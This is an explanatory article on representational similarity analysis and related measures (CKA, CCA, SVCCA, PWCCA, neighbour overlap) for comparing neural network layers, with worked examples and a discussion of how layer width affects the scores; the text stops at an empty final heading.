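# Representational similarity analysis of neural network layers and the effect of layer width

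## What does it mean to compare two layers?

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how alike the internal responses of two systems are, such as brains, computer models or parts of one neural network. A researcher shows both systems the same set of inputs, such as photographs, records the response to each, and checks whether pairs of inputs that produce similar responses in one system also do so in the other. Neuroscientists named the method in 2008. Machine learning researchers now use it and several related methods to find out whether separately trained networks end up organised in the same way, at what depth they agree, and what happens when a network gets wider.

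A neural network is a chain of layers, each made up of simple units called neurons. Each neuron turns the numbers it receives from the previous layer into a single number, its activation. An input such as a photograph therefore produces a list of d activations in a layer of d neurons. Stacking the lists for n inputs gives the activation matrix, which has n rows and d columns. Each row holds the whole layer's response to one input, and each column holds one neuron's activations across all the inputs. Here, "representation" means only the activations that a layer produces in response to a particular set of inputs, so changing the inputs changes the representation.

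The number of columns, d, is the layer's width. In a dense layer, where every neuron receives every output of the previous layer, width is the number of neurons. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across an image, and each filter, or channel, gives one activation at every position. Its activation matrix has channels times positions columns, so 64 channels on a 32 by 32 grid give 65,536 columns. Researchers widen a convolutional network by adding channels while keeping the grid the same size. A transformer, the design behind current language models, represents each word or word fragment as a vector, and its width is the length of that vector, called the embedding size.

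### Why neurons cannot be paired off

Comparing two layers by matching their neurons in order is unreliable, because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. If neurons 3 and 40 swap places and keep their incoming and outgoing connections, the network computes exactly what it did before. Even ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and because training starts from random weights, nothing makes two training runs produce the same order.

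A neuron in one layer often has no single counterpart in the other. One network may use a combination of twenty neurons to compute what another computes with one. A layer's activations can be treated as points in a space with one axis per neuron, where each point represents an input. If all the points are rotated together, the next layer can undo the rotation by adjusting its weights, so the network's output doesn't have to change. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) adds that if the initial weights favour no direction, as with independent Gaussian draws, training on rotated activations follows the same distribution of paths as training on the original ones.

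Layers also differ in width, and the neurons in a layer of 64 cannot be matched one-to-one with those in a layer of 256. Neuroscientists have the same problem when they compare brains. In *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008) reject neuron-to-neuron matching because different individuals have different numbers of neurons.

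Even a perfect pairing of neurons could miss much of the information in a layer, because that information is spread across neurons. Suppose one neuron's activation is an object's brightness plus its size, and another's is brightness minus size. Neither gives the size alone, but the difference between them does. Neuroscientists call this a population code. In *Representational geometry*, Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) treat each neuron as a dimension and each activity pattern as a point, and characterize a representation by how those points are arranged.

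### Comparing relations between inputs

We can avoid all of these problems by comparing relations between inputs instead of comparing neurons. Here are invented activations for three photographs in two layers of different width.

| Input | Layer A (2 neurons) | Layer B (3 neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 10, 0 | 6, 8, 7 |
| Dog | 10, 5 | 2, 11, 7 |
| Truck | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 7 |

No neuron in layer B behaves like either neuron in layer A. For instance, the first neuron in layer A has the same activation for the cat and the dog but a different one for the truck, and no neuron in layer B does this. Yet the distances between the inputs are the same in both layers. The cat is 5 units from the dog and 10 from the truck, and the dog is about 11.2 from the truck. The distances match because layer B is layer A after a rotation, with one extra neuron that has the same activation for every input.

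A table of such distances for every pair of inputs is a dissimilarity matrix. For n inputs, it has n rows and n columns regardless of the layer's width, so a layer of 64 neurons can be compared with a layer of 256. RSA then correlates the entries of the two matrices. Kriegeskorte and Kievit call this the "representational dissimilarity trick". The alternative is to fit an explicit mapping from one set of neurons to the other, which they note can be difficult and generally requires separate data.

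Representational similarity analysis requires both layers to receive the same inputs, and its result doesn't show which neuron does what. The result depends on how heavily a layer weights each feature as well as on which features are present. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) describes two hypothetical networks that have both learned to detect edges at every orientation. One spreads its neurons evenly over the orientations, and the other devotes most of them to a single one. The distances between inputs differ greatly between the two networks, even though the features are the same.

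### From psychology to machine learning

Psychologists had the idea of comparing similarities long before deep learning. Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued in 1970 that the mental representation of a square should be more similar to that of a rectangle than to that of a green flash, though it need not itself be square. Shepard called this match between the similarities among objects and the similarities among their representations second-order isomorphism. *Representation is representation of similarities* (Edelman, 1998) built a theory of vision on it. In this theory, a small number of tuned modules each measure how similar a seen shape is to one reference shape, and their outputs together place the shape in a space where similar shapes lie close together.

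Paul Churchland proposed that concepts are alike when they occupy similar positions in a network's activation space. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that nobody could say when two networks had the same space, since one would first have to establish that their dimensions represented the same thing. In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) replied that artificial networks can be compared by the distances between points in their activation spaces. The dimensions need not match, or even be equal in number, as long as those distances agree.

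To show this, Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort light readings from colour samples into five colour names. They encoded the readings in four ways, and each network had one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) of three neurons. Networks that shared an encoding but started from different random weights agreed closely, with correlations between their distances above 0.87. Across three of the four encodings, the correlations still exceeded 0.8. In an early experiment on the effect of layer width, they then varied the hidden layer from 1 to 10 neurons. Networks with one or two hidden neurons failed to learn the task. On the main encoding, networks with 3 to 10 had an average correlation of 0.934 with one another. The hidden layers' correlation with the input patterns was only 0.232, so the networks had not simply copied the structure of the input.

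This figure warrants some caution because any network that has learned to separate five colours will place most pairs of samples near or far according to their colour, which alone raises the correlation. Agreement across encodings was also fragile. In the second experiment, the correlation between the two remaining encodings fell to about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attributed to shorter training.

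*Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) turned the idea into a general framework and named it. It addressed neuroscience's lack of a common way to compare brain recordings and computer models. Electrodes record single cells, brain scanners record small cubes of tissue called voxels, and computer models have units that correspond to neither. A dissimilarity matrix can be computed from any of these, which allows them to be compared.

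The comparison of monkeys and humans that Kriegeskorte and colleagues published a month later is the classic demonstration. Two monkeys and four people saw the same 92 images of objects. The monkey data came from 674 single cells in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system, and the human data from 316 voxels in the same region. Across the 4,186 pairs of images, the monkey and human dissimilarities correlated at 0.49. The researchers shuffled the image labels 10,000 times and found that the match was far too strong to be due to chance. Some of it came from a coarse distinction between animate and inanimate things that both species share. The correlation remained among animate objects alone (0.51), was weaker among inanimate ones (0.20), and was absent among human faces, though 12 faces are too few to support a firm conclusion.

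Researchers first used deep networks in this work as candidate models of the brain. Storrs and colleagues compared nine image-recognition networks, layer by layer, with brain scans of 24 people who viewed 62 images. Training the networks to recognise objects considerably improved their match to the inferior temporal cortex. Reweighting the trained networks' features to fit the brain data improved the match by a further 124%. Real networks can therefore hold useful features in the wrong proportions, as in the imagined case of the edge detectors.

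Kornblith and colleagues compared networks with each other rather than with brains. They drew on both Laakso and Cottrell and the neuroscientists, but described each pair of inputs by a dot product instead of a distance. Their score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), identified corresponding layers in networks that had started from different random weights, where earlier scores had failed. *Mind over metrics*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, calls linear CKA the de facto standard in machine learning, but describes the literature as "hopelessly replete" with competing methods. Some of this excess is duplication, as Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) found when they surveyed cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*. Researchers in one field often redo work from another.

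### How to read a heatmap

Comparing two whole networks produces one score for every pair of layers, and researchers usually show the scores as a heatmap, a grid of coloured squares. The rows are the layers of one network from input to output, the columns are the layers of the other, and a brighter square means a higher score. This heatmap is easy to confuse with a picture of a dissimilarity matrix, which is also a coloured grid, but its rows and columns are inputs instead of layers. The example below uses numbers, again invented, instead of colours.

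| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| **A2** | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| **A3** | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| **A4** | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The highest scores run down the diagonal, so each layer of network A most resembles the layer at the same depth in network B. Scores fall away from the diagonal because representations change step by step through a network. The exception is the lower right corner, where four nearly equal scores form a bright square because layers 3 and 4 have almost the same representation in both networks, which means the last layer changes little. If network B were twice as deep as network A, the bright band would still run from corner to corner, but it would cover about two columns in each row.

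When a researcher compares a network with itself, the two halves of the grid mirror each other and the diagonal is always exactly 1, so the useful information is how quickly the scores fall away from the diagonal. In any grid, a single square means little on its own. A score of 0.88 stands out if the rest of the row is around 0.4, but not if the whole grid is above 0.85. A colour scale that starts at 0.8 can make the second grid look like the first.

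### Width and effective dimension

Width still matters when comparing layers, even though a dissimilarity matrix is the same size for every layer. The reason lies in the difference between the number of neurons in a layer and the number of different things those neurons do.

If all 1,000 neurons in a layer copy one signal, the layer's activations lie on a single line through activation space. The Euclidean distance between the activations for any two inputs is about 32 times (the square root of 1,000) as large as in a layer with just one such neuron. Overall scale doesn't affect correlation, so RSA on those distances gives the two layers a perfect score despite their different widths.

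A layer's principal components are directions in activation space, ranked by how much the activations vary along them from input to input. The first is the direction of greatest variation, the second is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Kornblith and colleagues plotted an image-recognition network's responses along the first two components, and the plot looked similar for a second network trained from different random weights. Distances between inputs depend mainly on the components with the most variation, which helps explain why these distances are similar across networks even though individual neurons don't match.

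The effective dimension of a layer is the number of directions that carry most of the variation. A common measure is the participation ratio. It starts from the centred Gram matrix, the n by n table of dot products between the layer's responses to each pair of inputs, computed after subtracting each neuron's average activation. The eigenvalues of this matrix, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, give the amount of variation along each principal component, and the participation ratio is

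(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

For the 1,000 copies, only one eigenvalue is nonzero, so the ratio is 1. For 1,000 neurons that vary independently and by equal amounts, the ratio approaches 1,000, given enough inputs. Two components with eigenvalues of 9 and 1 give 100/82, or about 1.2, because the second component contributes little. The effective dimension cannot exceed the layer's width or n − 1, so with 100 photographs it is at most 99, however wide the layer is.

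Width can therefore affect a comparison in three ways. First, when a layer has many neurons and the researcher has few inputs, some scores come out high by chance, even for layers that have nothing in common. Second, a wider network may learn a different solution to the same task, or learn the same solution more reliably. Third, a narrow layer must either leave out features that a wide one has room for or squeeze them into overlapping directions (superposition).

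## How is the similarity of two layers computed?

Most methods for comparing layers first turn each layer's activation matrix into a table of relations between inputs, then measure how well the two tables agree. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, describes RSA this way, with an inner function that scores each pair of inputs within a layer and an outer function that compares the resulting tables. Changing either function can greatly change the similarity score for the same two layers.

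Four inputs and two tiny layers are enough to work through the calculations by hand.

| Input | Layer A (2 neurons) | Layer B (1 neuron) |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Dog | 1, −1 | 1 |
| Car | −1, 1 | −1 |
| Truck | −1, −1 | −1 |

Layer A's first neuron separates the animals from the vehicles, as does layer B's only neuron. Layer A's second neuron separates the cat and the car from the dog and the truck, which might reflect size. Layer B therefore has only the first of layer A's two features.

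### RSA step by step

The researcher first chooses a set of inputs. *Individual differences among deep neural network models* (Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues, 2020), for example, used 1,000 test images, 100 from each of ten categories, to compare ten image-recognition networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The researcher then runs the inputs in the same order through the two networks being compared and records the activations at the chosen layers, which gives one activation matrix per layer.

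The next step is to choose a measure of dissimilarity. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points in activation space. Squared Euclidean distance is the sum of the squared differences over all the neurons, which gives extra weight to pairs that are far apart. Correlation distance, which is popular in neuroscience, is 1 minus the Pearson correlation, taken across neurons, between the layer's responses to the two inputs. It ranges from 0 for matching patterns to 2 for opposite ones.

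Correlation distance doesn't depend on how strongly the layer responds overall. But two inputs that barely activate the layer can end up far apart, because small random differences between weak patterns count as much as large differences between strong ones. Correlation distance also needs more than a few neurons. In layer B, each input has only one activation, so there is no pattern to correlate and the distance is undefined.

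With squared Euclidean distance, the example gives these values:

| Pair | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat–dog | 4 | 0 |
| Cat–car | 4 | 4 |
| Cat–truck | 8 | 4 |
| Dog–car | 8 | 4 |
| Dog–truck | 4 | 4 |
| Car–truck | 4 | 0 |

The dissimilarity matrix for four inputs has 16 entries. The four on the diagonal are zero, since every input is at distance zero from itself, and the other 12 give the distance for each pair twice. For n inputs, RSA uses only the n(n − 1)/2 entries above the diagonal, which comes to 6 for four inputs and 499,500 for the 1,000 images that Mehrer and colleagues used.

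The last step is to correlate the two columns. The average distance is 5.33 in layer A and 2.67 in layer B. Multiplying the two deviations from these averages for each pair and adding up the products gives 10.67. The squared deviations add up to 21.33 in each column, so the Pearson correlation is 10.67/21.33, or 0.50.

Papers also differ in the outer function. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) computes RSA with Spearman's correlation, which compares the ranks of the distances instead of their values. Mehrer and colleagues square the Pearson correlation to get the share of variance the two matrices have in common. Squaring would turn the 0.50 above into 0.25, so a reader needs to know which version a paper reports.

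### Centred kernel alignment

Linear CKA starts from dot products instead of distances. The dot product of two inputs is the sum, over all neurons, of the activation for one input times the activation for the other. In layer A, the cat's dot product is 2 with itself, 0 with the dog, 0 with the car and −2 with the truck. The Gram matrices of the two layers hold these numbers for every pair, with the columns in the order cat, dog, car, truck:

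| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| **Cat** | 2, 0, 0, −2 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| **Dog** | 0, 2, −2, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| **Car** | 0, −2, 2, 0 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |
| **Truck** | −2, 0, 0, 2 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |

The overlap of the two matrices is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Each row contributes 4, so the overlap is 16.

The same number comes out of a comparison between neurons. Write K and L for the Gram matrices of layers A and B, a(i, p) for the activation of neuron p in layer A on input i, and b(i, q) for the activation of neuron q in layer B. K(i, j) is the sum of a(i, p) a(j, p) over layer A's neurons, and L(i, j) is the sum of b(i, q) b(j, q) over layer B's. Multiplying them out gives a term a(i, p) a(j, p) b(i, q) b(j, q) for every pair of neurons. For one such pair, adding these terms over all i and j gives the sum of a(i, p) b(i, q) over the inputs, multiplied by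 itself. Therefore

Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) = Σ [Σᵢ a(i, p) b(i, q)]²,

where the left-hand sum runs over all pairs of inputs and the outer sum on the right runs over all pairs of neurons, one from each layer. In the example, the dot product of layer B's neuron with layer A's first neuron is 4, and with the second it is 0. The squares add up to 16, as before.

Kornblith and colleagues based their argument for CKA on this identity. It shows that comparing how two layers relate the inputs is equivalent to comparing every neuron in one layer with every neuron in the other. This requires neither pairing neurons nor fitting a mapping between the layers, whereas canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and Procrustes distance do fit such a mapping. Researchers can also compute whichever side of the identity takes less computation. The left side uses n by n tables, where n is the number of inputs, and the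 right side uses tables whose dimensions are the layer widths, so the left side is better for wide layers and the right side for narrow layers with many inputs.

Two adjustments turn the overlap into CKA. The first, centring, subtracts each neuron's average activation across the inputs. In the example the averages are already zero, but in many real layers all the activations are zero or positive. If every activation in both layers of the example were 10 higher, the score without centring would be 0.995, because the common offset would outweigh the differences between inputs.

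The other adjustment is normalisation. The overlap grows with the size of the activations, so CKA divides it by the size of each centred Gram matrix:

CKA = Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) / [√(Σ K(i, j)²) × √(Σ L(i, j)²)].

For the example, this is 16/(√32 × √16), or 0.71. Randomly re-pairing the four inputs gives 0.47 on average, so 0.71 is weaker evidence of similarity than it may seem.

The parts of this formula are older than CKA. The overlap of the centred matrices, divided by (n − 1)², is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a statistic for testing whether two sets of variables are independent. The linear form of the whole formula is the RV coefficient, which statisticians introduced in 1976.

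Now suppose that layer A contains two copies of each neuron. This doubles its width from 2 to 4 and doubles every dot product and squared distance. Neither score depends on overall scale, so CKA stays at 0.71 and RSA at 0.50. Copying only the neuron that separates animals from vehicles instead raises CKA to 0.89 and RSA to 0.87. The layer has no new information, but more of its neurons now carry the feature it shares with layer B. The two hypothetical edge-detecting networks of Storrs and colleagues show the same effect.

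### Why large principal components dominate

A layer's principal components make this weighting explicit. Let λₚ be the eigenvalues of layer A's centred Gram matrix, one for each component, and μₛ those of layer B's. Let r(p, s) be the correlation, across inputs, between positions along component p of layer A and positions along component s of layer B. Kornblith and colleagues show that

CKA = Σ λₚ μₛ r(p, s)² / [√(Σ λₚ²) × √(Σ μₛ²)],

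where the sum on top runs over all pairs of components, one from each layer. Every squared correlation is multiplied by both eigenvalues, so agreement between two large components counts far more than agreement between two small ones.

In the example, layer A has two components with eigenvalues of 4, and layer B has one component, also with an eigenvalue of 4. Layer B's component correlates perfectly with one of layer A's and not at all with the other, so the score is (4 × 4)/(√32 × 4), or 0.71 again. Everything in layer B is also in layer A, but the score is below 1 because the effective dimension is 2 for layer A and 1 for layer B.

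Multiplying the activations of layer A's first neuron by 3 raises one eigenvalue to 36 and leaves the other at 4. CKA rises to 0.99, although layer A still has a feature that layer B lacks. Multiplying the second neuron's activations by 3 instead lowers CKA to 0.11, although the shared feature is still present and just as easy to decode.

In the extreme case, one component accounts for nearly all the variation in a layer. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) point out in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* that CKA between two such layers is close to the squared correlation of their first components. The other components then have almost no effect on the score, even if they are useful to the network.

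### How RSA and CKA are related

RSA and CKA usually give different numbers, but *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis* (Williams, 2024) showed that they largely coincide once RSA includes a centring step. Linear CKA is exactly the cosine similarity of two doubly centred matrices of squared Euclidean distances, one for each layer. Cosine similarity is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the square roots of the two sums of squares. Double centring subtracts from each entry its row average and its column average, then adds back the average of the whole matrix, so that every row and column sums to zero.

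The proof takes a few lines. The squared distance between two inputs is

D(i, j) = K(i, i) + K(j, j) − 2K(i, j).

Double centring removes the term K(i, i) because it is constant along row i, and the term K(j, j) because it is constant down column j. This leaves −2 times the centred Gram matrix. Both layers have the same factor of −2, so it cancels in the cosine similarity.

In the example, the distances in each row average 4 in layer A's matrix and 2 in layer B's. Double centring therefore subtracts 4 from every entry of layer A's matrix and 2 from every entry of layer B's. The cat's row in layer A changes from 0, 4, 4, 8 to −4, 0, 0, 4, which is −2 times its row in the Gram matrix.

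This also explains the gap between 0.50 and 0.71. Pearson's correlation subtracts an average too, but RSA applies it only to the entries above the diagonal. Over all 16 entries, the correlation would also be 0.71, so the whole gap here comes from leaving out the diagonal. In real data the row averages usually differ, which creates a further difference. RSA with cosine similarity and no centring gives 0.87 for the same two layers.

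Centring matters most when two layers have little in common. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) gives a case with three inputs where CKA is 0 but the cosine similarity of the uncentred distances is about 1/3, the lowest value possible for three points in a plane. For example, this happens if one layer's activations are 0, 0 and 1 and the other's are 1, −1 and 0. The squared distances are then 0, 1, 1 in one layer and 4, 1, 1 in the other, and their Pearson correlation is −1, so the same two layers can be rated unrelated, somewhat similar or exactly opposed depending on the formula.

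Williams leaves open whether RSA should always include centring. The equivalence between RSA and CKA doesn't extend to rank correlations such as Spearman's, which are hard to analyse mathematically. Where it holds, researchers can apply statistical results for one method to the other. For example, existing bounds on how many inputs are needed to estimate CKA accurately also apply to RSA.

### Neighbour overlap

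RSA and CKA use every pair of inputs, including pairs of unrelated inputs. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that the exact similarity of an orange and Bill Gates may not matter much. They prefer a score that depends only on which inputs lie closest together.

For each input i, the researcher lists its k nearest neighbours in layer A, N_A(i), and in layer B, N_B(i). Neighbour overlap is the average share of neighbours that appear on both lists:

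mKNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

The score runs from 0 to 1. If an input has 4 of its 10 neighbours in common between the two layers, it contributes 0.4. Huh and colleagues used 10 neighbours and about 1,000 inputs. The neighbours' order and distances don't affect the score. *ReSi* includes a variant, Jaccard similarity, that divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct inputs across the two lists of neighbours. The same input would then contribute 4/16, or 0.25.

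Huh and colleagues show how to turn CKA into neighbour overlap in two steps. The first step restricts the overlap of the Gram matrices to pairs that are neighbours in both layers, which gives a local version of CKA. The second replaces each remaining product with 1, so that all shared neighbours count equally, which gives neighbour overlap up to a constant factor.

An input is either in a neighbour list or not, so small changes in activations can change the overlap a lot. In layer A, the cat is equally far from the dog and the car, so its single nearest neighbour is undefined. Shrinking the second neuron's activations by 10% makes the dog the nearest. All four inputs then have the same nearest neighbour in both layers, and the overlap for k = 1 is 1. Stretching those activations by 10% instead makes the car the nearest, and the overlap is 0. CKA with layer B differs less between these two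 versions of layer A, falling from 0.78 to 0.64. With many inputs and a larger k, such changes in the neighbour lists partly average out.

### Computing CKA in batches

Storing the activations of wide layers takes a lot of memory. For the convolutional layer described earlier, with 64 channels and 65,536 columns, the activations for 10,000 images take up about 2.6 gigabytes at four bytes per number. With ten times as many channels, they would take up 26 gigabytes. Computing a heatmap requires the activations of every layer in both networks.

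Nguyen and colleagues avoid storing all of this by working on small batches of inputs. For each batch, they compute the overlap between the two layers' Gram matrices and the overlap of each matrix with itself. They average each of these three quantities over all the batches, then combine the averages into one CKA score. In their experiments, they used batches of 256 images and went through the test set ten times, drawing images without replacement within each pass.

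The ordinary overlap is too high in small batches. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, trace this to the diagonal of the Gram matrices, where each input is paired with itself and contributes a large value even if the layers are unrelated. The diagonal makes up a larger share of the matrix when the batch is smaller. Nguyen and colleagues therefore use an unbiased estimator of HSIC, which sets the diagonal to zero and corrects the remaining sums. On the four-input example, this estimator lowers CKA from 0.71 to 0.50, the same value as RSA, which also leaves out the diagonal.

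With this correction, the expected value of each average doesn't depend on the batch size, and Nguyen and colleagues prove that the batch score converges to the value for the whole dataset. The score still has some bias because it is a ratio of estimates, and Xiong and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. Batches also leave many pairs of inputs uncompared. With 10,000 images, ten passes in batches of 256 cover at most about a quarter of the 50 million pairs, but that sample is large enough to estimate an average.

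### Choices that change the score

The choice of dissimilarity measure can affect the result as much as a real difference between networks. Mehrer and colleagues compared the last layer across pairs of networks with the same architecture, using the same networks and images for each measure. The pairs shared 44% of the variance in their dissimilarities when dissimilarity was measured by correlation distance, and 74% when it was measured by Euclidean distance.

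The measured similarity also depends on what counts as an input. Averaging the activations over the 100 images in each category and comparing the ten category averages raised the figures to 88% and 95%. The networks arranged the categories in much the same way but differed in how they arranged the individual images within them.

CKA requires a similar choice of kernel, the function that fills the Gram matrix. Linear CKA uses the dot product. The main alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−D/2σ²), where D is the squared Euclidean distance between two inputs and σ is a bandwidth set by the researcher. Williams shows that using this kernel is equivalent to replacing D with a distance that grows at first and then levels off, so differences in D among far-apart pairs hardly count. A smaller σ makes it level off sooner. In the four-input example, CKA drops from 0.71 with the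 linear kernel to 0.68 with the RBF kernel when σ is 0.8 times the median distance, and to 0.59 when σ is 0.4 times the median.

Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA with different kernels on ten networks that had the same architecture but different random starting weights. For each layer in one network, they checked whether the most similar layer in another was the one at the same position. With linear CKA, it was 99.3% of the time. With an RBF kernel, the figure was also 99.3% when σ was 0.8 times the median distance, but it fell to 99.1% at 0.4 times and 80.6% at 0.2 times. Since the two kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, they used the linear one by default.

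Normalisation had a much larger effect on the same test. Linear HSIC, which is linear CKA without the division, identified the right layer only 22.2% of the time. Without the division, a layer with large activations can overlap more with any given layer than that layer's true match does. Huh and colleagues use a different kind of normalisation, rescaling each input's activations to length 1 before the comparison. This removes differences in how strongly a layer responds to different inputs, whereas the division in CKA removes only the layer's overall scale.

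Outliers are a particular problem in transformers, where a few coordinates can have far larger values than the rest. Suppose layer A had a third neuron with activations of 10, −10, −10 and 10. Its eigenvalue would be 400, compared with 4 for each of the others, and CKA with layer B would fall from 0.71 to 0.01. Huh and colleagues limit this effect by truncating values above the 95th percentile. If the extreme values carry information, truncation also discards real differences between inputs, so scores with and without it are computed from somewhat different representations.

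Finally, many layers produce several activation vectors per input, and the researcher must choose how to combine them. In a convolutional layer, keeping the vectors for all positions side by side preserves where each feature occurs, so the same object in two different places can give two very different rows. Averaging over positions removes that difference and cuts the 65,536 columns of the layer described above to 64. Language models have one vector for each token, which is a word or word fragment. Huh and colleagues compared language models reading captions with vision models viewing the matching images. They found a clear similarity when they averaged over all the tokens, but no strong sign of one when they used only the last token's vector. Using the last token did work when the researchers put the caption inside a prompt asking what the image showed, though the scores were slightly lower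 than with averaging.

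## Which differences between layers should a score ignore?

A similarity score is invariant to a change in a layer if the change never affects the score. RSA with Euclidean distances, for example, is invariant to rotation, so it gives a perfect score to a layer and a rotated copy of it. Some measures ignore much more than rotation, and others less.

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys more than thirty measures and arranges the changes they ignore in a hierarchy. The mildest is reordering the neurons, which swaps columns of the activation matrix. Rotation, which here includes reflection, covers reordering as a special case and preserves every distance between inputs. Uniform scaling multiplies all the activations, and so all the distances, by the same number.

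An invertible linear map replaces each neuron with a weighted sum of the layer's neurons, chosen so that the original activations can be recovered. Rotation and uniform scaling are special cases, but other invertible linear maps change which inputs are close together. In layer A of the worked example, the cat is 2 units from both the dog and the car. Tripling the first neuron's activations leaves the dog 2 units from the cat but puts the car 6 units away.

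Kornblith and colleagues point out that a score that ignores both rotation and the rescaling of individual neurons must ignore every invertible linear map, because any such map amounts to a rotation, a stretch along each axis and another rotation.

### The case for ignoring all linear maps

Let X be a layer's activation matrix and W the weights of the next dense layer, whose neurons receive XW. If M is an invertible matrix, replacing X with XM and W with M⁻¹W gives XMM⁻¹W = XW, so the network's output stays the same for every input. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, and Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, preferred measures that ignore the change from X to XM, because such measures can compare networks whose neurons have no natural alignment.

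*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) adds experimental support. The researchers joined the first part of one trained image network to the last part of another through a single linear map plus a constant. The two networks had the same architecture but different random starting weights. When the researchers trained the map on the task itself, the joined networks usually came close to the second network's accuracy, and the worst case in one architecture still reached 80% of it. Fitting the map only to reproduce the second network's activations worked less well and failed badly at several layers.

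### The case against

The argument about undoing M applies to a trained network, but the scale of each direction affects how fast a network learns. Suppose gradient descent fits a linear output to layer A by least squares. Each step multiplies the error along a principal component with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size. Both of layer A's eigenvalues are 4, so with η = 0.01, about 66% of the error remains along each component after ten steps. Tripling the first neuron's activations raises its eigenvalue to 36, which leaves only about 1% of the error along that component after ten steps. Rotation doesn't change the eigenvalues, so it doesn't change the speed of learning.

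Kornblith and colleagues add that scale is consistent across networks, since different networks tend to have similar large principal components. A score that ignores all linear maps cannot distinguish networks that agree only on their largest components from networks that agree only on their smallest.

Mutual information, which measures how much knowing one set of activations reduces uncertainty about another, ignores every invertible change, linear or not. Some networks are invertible, meaning that the input can be recovered from any layer. In such a network, mutual information is the same between every pair of layers, however differently they arrange the inputs.

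### A limit set by width

Kornblith and colleagues also proved that a score that ignores all invertible linear maps cannot distinguish between layers once they are wide enough. Let X and Y be the activation matrices of two layers of width d for the same n inputs, where d is at least n. Assume that both matrices have rank n, so no input's activations are a weighted sum of the other inputs' activations. If the score s ignores invertible linear maps of its first layer, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for any third layer Z.

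1. The n rows of X are independent, so we can add d − n more rows to get a square, invertible matrix X′. Doing the same for Y gives Y′.
2. Let M = X′⁻¹Y′. This is a product of invertible matrices, so M is invertible, and X′M = Y′.
3. The first n rows of that equation are XM = Y, so Y is just X after an invertible linear map.
4. The score ignores such maps, so s(X, Z) = s(XM, Z) = s(Y, Z).

If the score also ignores linear maps of its second layer, the same argument lets us replace Z with any other full-rank layer of the same width, provided that width is also at least n. Every such pair of layers then gets the same score, whether or not the networks are trained or similar to each other. With at least as many dimensions as points, a linear map can move linearly independent points to any other linearly independent positions, so the score can't depend on how the points are arranged. For centred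 activations, this already happens at width n − 1, because the other rows determine the last one.

The convolutional layer described earlier has 65,536 columns, but CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, has only 50,000 training images. Even the whole training set is therefore too small to compare such layers with one of these scores. Rotation-invariant scores don't have this problem, because a rotation doesn't change the distances between inputs.

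One way to avoid the limit is to treat each image position as a separate input. With 10,000 images and a 32 by 32 grid, that layer's matrix has 10.24 million rows and only 64 columns. Raghu and colleagues do this when they compare the same layer in two networks. When they compare different layers, they keep the positions as separate columns, because the positions don't correspond to the same patches of the image.

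### Canonical correlations

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is the standard example of a measure that ignores all invertible linear maps. It finds a weighted sum of one layer's neurons and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then repeats this, with each new pair uncorrelated with all earlier ones, until the narrower layer has no directions left. The score is the average of these correlations or of their squares.

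In the notation used for CKA earlier, the average squared correlation is

Σ r(p, s)² / d,

where d is the width of the narrower layer and the sum again runs over all pairs of principal components. The eigenvalues have disappeared, so a component with a thousandth of the variation counts as much as the largest one.

Morcos and colleagues found evidence that many of these directions are noise. They compared layers during training with their final versions, and many of the correlations were still changing well after the network's performance had levelled off. A plain average over all directions therefore tends to understate how similar two layers are.

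Two common remedies are singular vector CCA (SVCCA) and projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA). SVCCA, proposed by Raghu and colleagues, discards the smallest principal components, keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance, and then applies CCA. PWCCA, proposed by Morcos and colleagues, keeps every direction but gives more weight to those that account for more of one layer's activations. Morcos and colleagues tested PWCCA on simulated layers of 200 neurons that shared some directions and had weak noise in the rest. As the number of shared directions fell, the plain average dropped sharply, SVCCA dropped less, and PWCCA stayed almost level. One drawback of PWCCA is that the result can depend on which layer supplies the weights.

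### Regression and rotation

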